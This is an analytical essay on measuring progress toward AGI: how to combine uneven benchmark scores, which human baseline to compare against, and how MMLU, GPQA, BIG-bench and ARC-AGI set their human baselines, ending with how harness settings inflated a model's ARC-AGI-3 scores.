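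The result depends heavily on the floor and the range of p. Fourati uses a floor of one in a million, and raising it to 1% would lift GPT-5 from 24% to about 36%. Fourati averages the curve from p = −1 to p = 1, but the half below 0 contributes almost nothing, so averaging only from 0 to 1 would give about 46%. Fourati limits p to between −1 and 1 because stricter formulas give scores near zero and looser ones hide failures. That is a sensible reason to choose a moderate range, but it doesn't show that the range should be −1 to 1.

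The measure also rises sharply when a score of zero improves. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, but the same formula would more than double its score on this measure, from 24% to about 55%. The dispute over whether saved notes count as memory affects at most ten points on the original scale, but it could determine most of a system's score on this one.

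Another difficulty is where to apply the strict formula, because each domain score is itself a total of narrower scores that are also uneven. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean inside the domains, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%, and its hearing score from 60% to about 1%. Fourati concludes that 24% is probably too generous. But if the formula were applied to narrower and narrower tasks, it would eventually include one that the system always fails, and the system's score would be close to zero, as it would be for most people.

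Fourati cites ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, as outside support for GPT-5's score of 24%. Two versions of the model got about 18% and 10% on the benchmark, which are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason for a percentage of puzzles solved to match a percentage of the way to AGI. The match also disappears in Fourati's own appendix, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets 67% on Fourati's measure, applied to 17 benchmarks, and 31% on ARC-AGI-2.

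A better argument for strictness would start from how abilities combine in real tasks. Suppose a customer service job requires a system to understand a request, remember the customer's history and work out a solution. If it succeeds at these steps 90%, 10% and 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes only 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 8%, of the jobs. The arithmetic mean, 63%, is far too high. But if each ability is needed for a different job, and the three jobs are equally common, the system does complete 63% of them. The right formula therefore depends on how often real tasks need several abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to think that they often do, since they compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, but that view is a poor fit with using an average.

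### How many people would pass?

Requiring an AI system to match the median person in every domain is a stricter standard than it sounds, because very few people are at or above the median in all of them.

Half of people reach the median in any one domain. If scores in the ten domains were independent, about 1 in 1,000 people (0.5^10) would reach the median in all ten.

If every pair of domains correlates at 0.5, exactly 1 in 11 people would beat the median in all ten domains. This can be modeled by giving each person eleven independent random numbers from the same bell curve, one for each domain and one extra. A person's score in each domain is that domain's number minus the extra one. Any two scores share half their variation, so they correlate at 0.5. The median score is zero, so a person beats the median in every domain exactly when their extra number is the smallest of the eleven. Each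 number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences*, Bryan and Mayer (2020) combined 60 articles and found an average correlation between broad abilities of 0.52 to 0.66, depending on the method. If every pair of domains had a correlation in that range, about 10% to 15% of people would pass. However, as Bryan and Mayer's *Technical Supplement* explains, these correlations are between abilities estimated by statistical models that correct for measurement error. Actual test scores include that error, so they correlate less. The loadings that Hajovsky and colleagues found for single tests imply an average correlation of about 0.32, at which about 4% of people would pass. If an evaluation used several tests in each domain, the pass rate would probably be between 4% and 15%.

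*Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults* gives results for 730 healthy adults who took five tests of fluid abilities. The study was meant to help doctors work out how many low scores are normal, but its results can also be used to count how many people would meet a minimum requirement on every test. The percentiles compare people with others of their own age.

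| Requirement on all five tests | All adults who pass | Adults with 16 or more years of education who pass |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the 84th percentile | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| At or above the 50th percentile | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| Above the 25th percentile | 37.7% | 45.9% |
| Above the 9th percentile | 71.9% | 77.4% |
| Above the 2nd percentile | 91.2% | 93.8% |

If the five scores were independent, 3.1% of adults would reach the median on all of them, and with a correlation of 0.32, 11% would. The real figure was 11.9%, which suggests the estimate of 4% for ten single tests is about right.

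More than half of the adults with 16 or more years of education had at least one score in the bottom quarter. This counts against treating a well-educated adult as someone who is good at everything. It also weakens Fourati's appeal to human psychology. Fourati is right that extreme imbalance in people tends to go with impairment, but a good deal of imbalance is normal.

One could reply that AGI doesn't have to resemble any particular person. Someone might want a machine that can replace the median worker at any task, and such a machine would need to reach the median in all of them. That goal is coherent, but "human-level" is a misleading name for it because most people would not meet that standard.

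A low minimum seems more useful. About nine in ten of these adults would pass if every score had to be above the 2nd percentile. GPT-5 would still fail, because it can't store new memories, and a person who couldn't would surely score below that level. An evaluator could combine this minimum with a required average, which would allow moderate weaknesses but not a missing ability. Another compromise is to allow one or two failures, as the eight-of-ten rules in some forecasting questions do. In the same data, 11.9% of adults reached the median on all five tests, and 33.6% reached it on at least four.

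### Combining benchmarks

Most comparisons of AI systems combine whichever benchmarks are available rather than using a theory of mental abilities. The formula used to combine the scores can change which system ranks first.

Fourati's appendix gives an example using scores on 17 benchmarks from a 2025 Google DeepMind report. Gemini 3 Pro leads under every formula. But OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beats Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean, by 58.2% to 56.5%, and loses on the geometric mean, by 39.7% to 42.3%. GPT-5.1 did better than Claude on 13 of the 17 benchmarks. It loses on the geometric mean because of ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding computer screens, where it scored 3.5% and Claude scored 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 wins on the geometric mean too, by 46.2% to 42.7%. So a formula that penalizes low scores more heavily makes the ranking depend more on whether a particular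 test is included.

In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues recalculated model rankings using different subsets of the tasks in existing test suites, including SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The rankings could change considerably, and a method could look best largely because of which tasks the suite contained.

Zhang and Hardt (2024) found a more general problem in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They treated a benchmark suite as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the order of two candidates shouldn't depend on who else is standing.

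Averaging ranks can easily break that condition. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third. A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so A has the better average. Now add two models that are worse than both on the first two tasks but come between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, with an average of 2, while B's average is still 1.67, so B now leads even though neither A nor B has changed.

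This can only happen if the tasks disagree about which model is better. Zhang and Hardt measured the effect in 18 existing benchmarks and found that the more diverse a benchmark was, the more its rankings shifted after changes that should not have mattered. This is a particular problem for tests of general intelligence, which have to be diverse.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, deals with a different weakness of averages, which is that they ignore difficulty. Ten points gained on an easy benchmark count the same as ten points on a very hard one. The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and then looks for the values that best fit this formula across all the available results:

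expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 88%, and one at 170 should score 98%. The second ten-point gain in capability raises the score much less than the first because the test has become too easy. The index can still measure that gain using harder tests. It estimates the difficulties from the pattern of results, so nobody has to choose them by hand, and the models don't all need to have taken the same tests.

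GPT-5 is at 150 on this scale. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, just before Astra's release, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5. Its 90% confidence interval, 159.3 to 165.8, included the estimates for several rivals, so its lead was uncertain. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. The index also ranks GPT-5.1 (149.6) above Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9), as the arithmetic mean does.

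The ECI tracks progress better than a plain average, but it can't be used to tell whether AGI has arrived, because it has no human baseline and its numbers only have meaning relative to other models. It also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Krakauer found some support for this, since a single factor explained most of the differences between models, although the factor's share was falling. A jagged profile appears in the ECI mainly as a poor fit to the formula, and abilities that the benchmarks don't test don't appear at all.

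### Scoring every possible environment

If the trouble comes from choosing a few tasks and weights by hand, one drastic solution is to include every possible task and let mathematics set the weights. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count most.

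This measure is a weighted sum with an infinite domain list. It is fully compensatory and has no human baseline, although a person's score could in principle serve as one. Nobody can calculate anyone's score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment.

The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula still depend on human judgement, because they are based on program length, which varies with the programming language. Someone has to choose a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that fixes the language. A program for one machine can run on another with a translator, which adds a fixed number of bits. For many purposes that addition hardly matters, but here each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 100-bit translator can change the weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

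Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that always presses the same button, they construct a reference machine whose shortest programs describe environments that permanently stop giving reward after any departure from that agent's behaviour. Because these environments receive nearly all the weight, the agent's score can be made arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also show that an agent that is optimal under one machine can score close to the minimum under another, and they conclude that this measure of intelligence is entirely subjective.

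A natural machine, perhaps one based on an ordinary programming language, would probably give more sensible scores than the contrived machines in the proof. But there is no agreed definition of a natural machine, so somebody would still have to choose one, and that choice would set the weight of every environment.

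## Median person, skilled worker or top expert

Legg and Hutter's formula has no human baseline, but Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, now describes AGI by comparing it with people. The Decoder reports two versions in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*. His "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. His "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. Two people who accept Legg's forecast could therefore give dates for AGI that are years apart, depending on which version they mean.

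### Seven human baselines

People who write about AGI use at least seven baselines, listed here roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

- **The median adult.** The comparison is with all adults, whatever their training. Legg's minimal AGI is close to this.
- **The median adult with a secondary education.** Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, or high school in the US. They want to sample widely, but they also want people whose abilities have had time to develop through schooling.
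- **The well-educated adult.** Hendrycks and colleagues use this baseline and require a score of 100%.
- **A percentile of skilled adults.** This is the baseline in *Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), and it excludes people who don't have the skill at all.
- **The typical worker in the job.** Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a report that describes AGI as able to perform nearly all cognitive tasks "as well as a human professional".
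- **The top expert in every field.** The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls a system at this level a top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **A composite of the best human at each task.** This imaginary person combines the best performances of many people.

The well-educated adult is a harder baseline than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues say they mean abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not "a superhuman aggregate" of everything such people know between them. But their sample questions cover the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and a system has to master all the material to score 100%. Suppose 80% of well-educated adults can answer each of 20 questions like these, and that knowing one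 answer is independent of knowing another. They would get 16 right on average, but only about 1% of them would get all 20. In reality, people who know one answer are more likely to know others, so more of them would pass, but the 100% rule still pushes the standard towards the aggregate that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to avoid.

People can also use a definition's human baseline without its full requirement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim uses the same baseline as the Hendrycks definition but replaces "all" with "many", and the paper's audit found that it fails under the full definition.

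TED-AI has a similar gap between its description and its test. The AI Futures Project's test is whether a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI computing power. If a "job" means one person's post, this test is easier to meet than the description, because top experts hold only a small share of remote posts and an AI could automate 95% of posts without matching any top expert.

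Readers can easily miss this baseline in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), because the plots of how its forecasts have changed are labeled "AGI" but show TED-AI, which is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal one. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* also reserves "full" AGI for systems at or above top expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks. A reader of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked whether TED-AI includes visual and spatial work, such as designing a machine with hundreds of moving parts as well as an expert mechanical engineer would. It does if the phrase "virtually all cognitive tasks" in its definition is taken literally.

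The composite is harder to match than any real expert. Suppose one top lawyer scores 98 for drafting and 82 for negotiation, and another scores 82 and 98. Both average 90, but the composite scores 98 for both skills. Burnell and colleagues mention a version of this standard, in which a system must equal the best score in the human sample on every faculty. They prefer the 99th percentile, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. A maximum also tends to rise with the number of people tested. If a test has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like most IQ tests, the best of 100 people will typically score about 138 and the best of 10,000 about 158. A system that scored 145 would probably beat the best of 100 people but not the best of 10,000.

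### The Levels of AGI scale

Morris and colleagues grade AI systems on depth (how well they perform a task compared with people) and breadth (the range of tasks they can do). A September 2025 revision renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso".

| Level | Human baseline | Examples of narrow systems | Examples of general systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
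| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
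| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None |

The examples in the last column date from 2023 and the revision kept them, so they don't show how Morris and colleagues would rate Astra.

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English, which is nearly everyone in an English-speaking country. For programming, they are only the adults who can program. So an AI at Level 2 writes about as well as an ordinary literate adult, which may be much worse than a typical journalist, but it programs about as well as a typical programmer.

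Morris and colleagues don't always follow their own rule. They rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert, which should mean that it outperforms 90% of people who can draw. They justify the rating by saying that its images are better than most people can draw. Most people don't draw well, so this shows only that DALL-E 2 beats the median adult.

They also don't specify what share of tasks a system must pass. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile "on most cognitive tasks", and elsewhere they refer to passing the majority of a future benchmark. Yet they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%, since individual people's abilities are also uneven. A system with uneven abilities could easily pass if "most" meant 51% of tasks and fail if it meant 95%. Their scale also has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports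 criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who propose five grades instead, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

A single definition can be read as fitting very different levels of the scale. Morris and colleagues say that OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, best matches Exceptional AGI, at the 99th percentile. But OpenAI's wording doesn't require that level, and a system slightly better than the typical worker in most jobs would arguably meet the definition at Level 2.

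### Ten jobs and five workers

In a hypothetical example, ten skilled jobs each have a test scored out of 100. In every job, a randomly chosen adult with no training scores 20, the median person doing the job scores 70, and a top performer scores 90. An AI scores 65 in eight of the jobs and 75 in the other two.

| Baseline | Score to beat | Jobs in which the AI wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random adult | 20 | 10 |
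| Median worker in the job | 70 | 2 |
| Top performer | 90 | 0 |

Someone could accurately report that the AI outperforms humans in all ten jobs, in two of them or in none, depending on which humans it is compared with.

The baseline also affects how fast progress seems to be. If the next version of the AI scores six points higher in every job, it gets 71 in eight jobs and 81 in two. It then beats the median worker in all ten jobs instead of two, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. But it still beats random adults in all ten jobs and top performers in none, so those comparisons show no change.

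Even within a single job, "the typical worker" can mean the median worker or the average one. Suppose five salespeople sell 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 units a week. The median is 2 and the mean is 4, so an AI that sells 3 units beats the median worker but falls short of the average. It outsells three of the five people, but if the company replaces all five with copies of the AI, weekly sales fall from 20 to 15.

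The median answers the question of how many workers the AI can outdo, and the mean shows what would happen if it replaced everyone. Neither tells the company what to do. Its best choice is to keep its star and replace the two people who sell 1 unit and the one who sells 2, which raises sales to 25. (Replacing the person who sells 3 makes no difference.)

The choice of human baseline matters most in work where a few people produce much of the value, and research may be an example. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a top researcher at an AI company gets about four times as much value from each chosen experiment as the median researcher does. If that's right, an AI that matched the median researcher would still be far from replacing the best ones. That would be a good reason to use top experts as the baseline when forecasting the automation of research, but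 not when asking whether AI could do most people's jobs.

### Adults' reading and arithmetic

The OECD made one of the more careful attempts to compare computers with named groups of people, using its Survey of Adult Skills. The survey tests adults aged 16 to 65 and sorts them into proficiency levels. A person at a given level has a 67% chance of correctly answering a question at that level. In 2016, Stuart Elliott asked 11 computer scientists which of the survey's questions AI could answer. He concluded that AI was at about Level 2 in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. More than half of adults were at that level or below.

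Elliott's OECD report, *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, also considered a narrower group, people who use these skills at work. It found that only 13% of workers used them every day and were clearly more proficient than computers.

A second panel rated AI in 2021 for the OECD report *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* Eleven experts judged both subjects, and four specialists in mathematical reasoning joined them for numeracy. The table compares the share of questions that a majority thought AI could answer with the expected success of different groups of adults.

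| Subject | AI, as judged by the experts | Average adults | Level 2 adults | Level 3 adults | Level 4 adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 80% | 50% | 41% | 67% | 86% |
| Numeracy | 66% | 57% | 52% | 74% | 90% |

AI did better than average adults in both literacy and numeracy. It beat Level 3 adults in literacy but not in numeracy, and it did worse than Level 4 adults in both. So even on a test of two basic skills, whether AI passed depended on which adults it was compared with.

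These are opinions about what AI could do, since no AI system took the test. The literacy estimate is fairly solid, because on average 78% of the experts who gave a definite answer agreed with the majority. In numeracy, five experts thought AI would fail most of the questions and five thought it would pass most of them, so a single vote often decided the result. Much of the disagreement arose because some experts pictured a separate program for each question, while others pictured a single system that could handle any such problem. They didn't realise they were disagreeing about generality, at least until they discussed their ratings as a group.

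The scores are out of date. The experts often had GPT-3 in mind, which came before ChatGPT, and they expected AI to answer every question in both tests by 2026. But even full marks wouldn't settle how AI compares with people. Counting the objects in a picture tests a person's counting, but the OECD points out that it also tests a machine's ability to recognise objects. The highest group in the table also consists of good readers, not people who read for a living, so an AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy, as the OECD thought possible in 2021, and still be a poor proofreader or lawyer.

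### The argument from hiring

Todd thinks that such comparisons with the general population miss the point. Beating randomly selected humans "isn't very interesting", he writes, because employers don't hire randomly selected humans for most jobs. With one unstated step filled in, his argument goes like this:

1. Employers fill most jobs with people who specialise in them.
2. An AI can take over a job only if it does the work about as well as the specialist whom the employer would otherwise use.
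3. AGI matters because it could take over people's work, and so act like an addition to the labour force instead of a tool.
4. So the human baseline in each job should be a person who does that job.

The first premise is true of surgeons and accountants, but less true of jobs that almost anyone can learn in a week. The typical worker in those jobs is close to a random adult with a week's practice, so the choice of baseline matters less. It hardly matters for everyday skills. Before Astra came out, Todd noted that AI was worse than almost all humans at organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. A system that can't do something nearly everyone can do falls short whether the baseline is a random adult or a specialist.

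The second premise leaves out cost and customers' preferences. An employer might prefer an AI that scores 65 to a worker who scores 70 if the AI costs a tenth as much, and might reject one that scores 75 if customers insist on dealing with a person. Open Philanthropy's definition partly accounts for this by requiring that AGI could do the tasks "readily", meaning that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they made it a priority. Morris and colleagues prefer to judge a system's potential and set aside legal and social obstacles to using it. That makes the baseline simpler but weakens its link with hiring, which was the reason for choosing specialists.

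Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Someone who cares more about general intelligence than about labour can reply that no human meets the specialist standard. In the ten-job example, a typical worker scores 70 in one job and about 20 in the other nine, an average of 25. The AI averages 67. It is far more general than any of these workers, but it fails in eight of the ten jobs because it is compared with a different specialist in each. Between 4% and 15% of people might reach the median in ten mental abilities, but practically nobody could match the median surgeon, translator, programmer and accountant, so only a whole workforce meets the specialist standard. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same distinction when they say their definition is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

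Supporters of the specialist baseline can reasonably argue that comparing a single AI system with a workforce is less strange than it seems, because companies can run many copies of one model and have it do ten jobs at once. The average of 25 also doesn't reflect how general people are, since most adults could learn several of the ten jobs even if they can't do them today. An untrained adult's score of 20 mostly reflects a lack of training, whereas the AI's developers have already trained it on a huge amount of relevant material.

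This suggests using an ordinary adult after training as a baseline between the random adult and the specialist. The AI Futures Project uses something like it when defining superintelligence, a stage beyond TED-AI at which a system is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional. Its "median professional" is what the median would be if everyone who took the SATs, the US college admission tests, had professional training in the task, rather than the median of the people now in the profession. Otherwise the standard would depend on how large and selective each profession is. An AI could match the median member of a profession that accepts nearly everyone but fall short of the median in an equally hard profession that accepts only the best applicants.

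Another possibility is to test the ability to learn. Morris and colleagues cite a definition by Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, under which AGI can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. An evaluator could give the AI a new recruit's training and see whether it comes to perform as well as existing workers. This would be fairer to both sides, because no human would have to be good at ten jobs at once and the AI couldn't pass merely because it already knew the material. For a job that takes years to learn, though, the test would be very slow if the AI had to learn at a human pace.

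If AGI matters because of its effects on work and research, Todd's argument also leaves unclear why AGI should have to match specialists in nearly every job. He accepts that an AI that was superb at scientific research and bad at most other jobs could transform the economy, and he recommends that people talk about specific milestones, such as automating AI research, whenever they can. His argument supports comparing an AI with radiologists when the question is whether it can replace them, but it doesn't show that an AI must beat radiologists, translators and all other specialists to count as "general".

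### Tools and deadlines

A commenter on Todd's article was sceptical of every human baseline, whether the human is an expert or a randomly chosen person. The commenter argued that such baselines seem arbitrary because human ability varies by orders of magnitude with the tools and time people have. An expert with pencil and paper is far better at mathematics than one without, and better still with Mathematica, a program that does algebra and calculus.

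A sensible default for specialists is to test them with the tools they normally use. Accountants work with spreadsheets, so testing them without spreadsheets would measure something no employer cares about. Morris and colleagues reason similarly about self-driving cars, which they would compare with a person using modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative. The default is less helpful for a randomly chosen adult, who has no usual tools for accounting.

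However, many specialists now normally use AI. Suppose the median worker scores 70 with ordinary software and 85 with an AI assistant. An AI that scores 75 on its own beats the worker using ordinary software but loses to the worker using the assistant. If the assistant is the AI being tested, the worker can submit its answers unchanged, so the worker should rarely score lower than the AI, although people sometimes replace a good answer with a bad one. The AI can therefore generally match the assisted worker but not clearly beat them, because each improvement in the AI also raises the worker's score.

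The AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder as an AI that can replace all of an AI company's programmers. Working alone, it must be as productive as those programmers would be without AI. This baseline is clear and doesn't shift as AI tools improve, but it doesn't match the choice companies face, because their programmers already use AI. A company with an Automated Coder might still get more done by keeping its programmers and giving them the AI.

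Deadlines can also reverse a result. Suppose a worker's report would score 50 after an hour and 90 after a week, while an AI's would score 75 after ten minutes and not improve with more time. The AI does better if the client needs the report within an hour, but the worker does better if the client can wait a week.

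## How benchmark suites measure their human baselines

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, has two human baselines that are about 55 points apart. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who published it in 2020, collected nearly 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing gets about 25%. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk got 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get 89.8%.

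No group of experts took the whole exam. Where results from a real exam were available, Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing questions. For the other subjects they made an educated guess. The "expert" score therefore combines the scores of strong candidates in 57 subjects, and it is reported to a decimal place even though it is partly a guess. The lower baseline, which comes from crowd workers, is not much more reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues gave no details about these workers, and people who earn small sums for quick online tasks have little reason to think hard about professional law.

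GPT-3 had already passed the lower baseline when the exam came out, scoring 43.9%. No model passed the higher one until December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0%. Google got that score by having the model answer each question 32 times and usually taking the most common answer. With the usual procedure, a single attempt after five worked examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, six points below the higher baseline. Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so differences of a point or two around 90% mean very little.

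David Rein and colleagues were much more careful with GPQA (2023), a set of 448 very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They hired people who had PhDs or were working towards them, and paid bonuses for correct answers. Experts in a question's own field got 65%. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour on a typical question and could use anything on the web except AI assistants. Crowd workers scored about the same on MMLU, which is a good reason not to compare human percentages across tests.

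Even GPQA's expert baseline depends on which mistakes, questions and experts are counted. Leaving out clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards raises it from 65% to 74%. Most AI companies report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that Rein and colleagues selected partly because the experts agreed on the answer and most non-experts got it wrong. That selection raises the experts' score to about 81% and lowers the non-experts' to about 22%, which is worse than guessing. When OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs in 2024, they scored about 70% on the same subset. OpenAI's o1 model scored 78% that September, above the new experts but below the original ones, and its successor o3 beat both groups in December.

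The third example is BIG-bench (2022), a collection of more than 200 tasks. Its creators hired a team of raters, let them search the internet, and published both the average rater's score and the best rater's. In April 2022, Google's PaLM model got a higher overall score than the average rater across 58 of the tasks, but the average rater did better on 35% of those 58. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues picked out 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average rater, and called them BIG-Bench Hard. On these, the average rater got 67.7% and the best got 94.4%. The best rater could be a different person for each task, so 94.4% is another composite.

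| Benchmark | Easier human line | When AI passed it | Harder human line | When AI passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Crowd workers, 34.5% | By September 2020 (GPT-3, 43.9%) | Estimated experts, 89.8% | December 2023 (Gemini Ultra, 90.0%) |
| GPQA | Skilled non-experts with web access, 34% | By November 2023 (GPT-4, 39%) | Newly recruited experts on Diamond, about 70% | September 2024 (o1, 78%) |
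| BIG-Bench Hard | Average rater, 67.7% | October 2022 (Codex, 73.9%) | Best rater on each task, 94.4% | After June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.1%, was just short) |

The gap between AI beating the lower human baseline and beating the higher one was more than three years on MMLU, about ten months on GPQA, and at least 20 months on BIG-Bench Hard.

### Puzzles scored by the number of moves

The ARC-AGI benchmarks have had a similar range of human baselines. Only two people were tested on the private tasks of the first version, and they scored 97% and 98%, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*. For the second version, ARC Prize tested more than 400 people and kept tasks that at least two of them could solve, so it could describe the whole test as solvable by humans. But *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that an average of 4.8 people solved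 each of the 120 semi-private tasks, out of nine or ten who tried. The average participant therefore scored 53% at most, which GPT-5.2 had already passed. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, at 95.8%. That is above both the average participant's score and the 85% required for the competition's grand prize, but below the 100% that people can collectively solve.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced these static puzzles with 135 small games that come without instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions. The ARC Prize Foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Staff asked them to finish up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. About ten people tried each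 game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, the AI gets

(h / a)²

for that level, up to a maximum of 115%. An AI that matches the baseline gets 100%, one that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an AI that finishes four levels out of five gets at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 67%. The total is the average over all the games.

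The baseline h is the median result among the people who completed that level, or the third-best result if four people completed it. Originally, h was the second-best result, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave lucky runs too much influence. The change can make a large difference to a strong system's score. If five people complete a level in 10, 12, 20, 30 and 40 actions and an AI needs 18, the AI scores (12 / 18)², or 44%, against the second-best player, and the maximum of 115% against the median player. ARC Prize found that the new baseline and a higher cap on level scores together added only half a point overall, but frontier models were scoring about 1% or less at the time.

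Leaving out the people who failed makes the baseline harder than "median human" suggests. ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, total 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, a success rate of 42%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players finished. In sp80, one of the hardest, two of 12 people completed all six levels, and the median player completed two. The weights cap that player's score at (1 + 2) / 21, or 14%, however efficiently they played.

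ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of its games means that at least two people solved each one, though readers could easily take it to mean that an ordinary person would solve them all. The commenter momom2 calls the claim "basically p-hacking", because ARC Prize selected games that some people could solve and then measured humans only by the people who succeeded. This is fair about the "100%" figure but too harsh about the selection. A test of whether AI can learn what people can learn has to leave out games that nobody can learn, and ARC Prize published the failures along with the successes.

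The failures also don't show what people can do. Among those who gave up within 20 minutes, the median attempt lasted 4.7 minutes, and a participant who abandoned a hard game lost just $5. The foundation excluded some sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort. With a $100 prize per game and no time limit, the success rate would probably have been well above 42%.

### Astra and the two harnesses

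A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize gives results for both harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
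| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did without the adapter at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the first score came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

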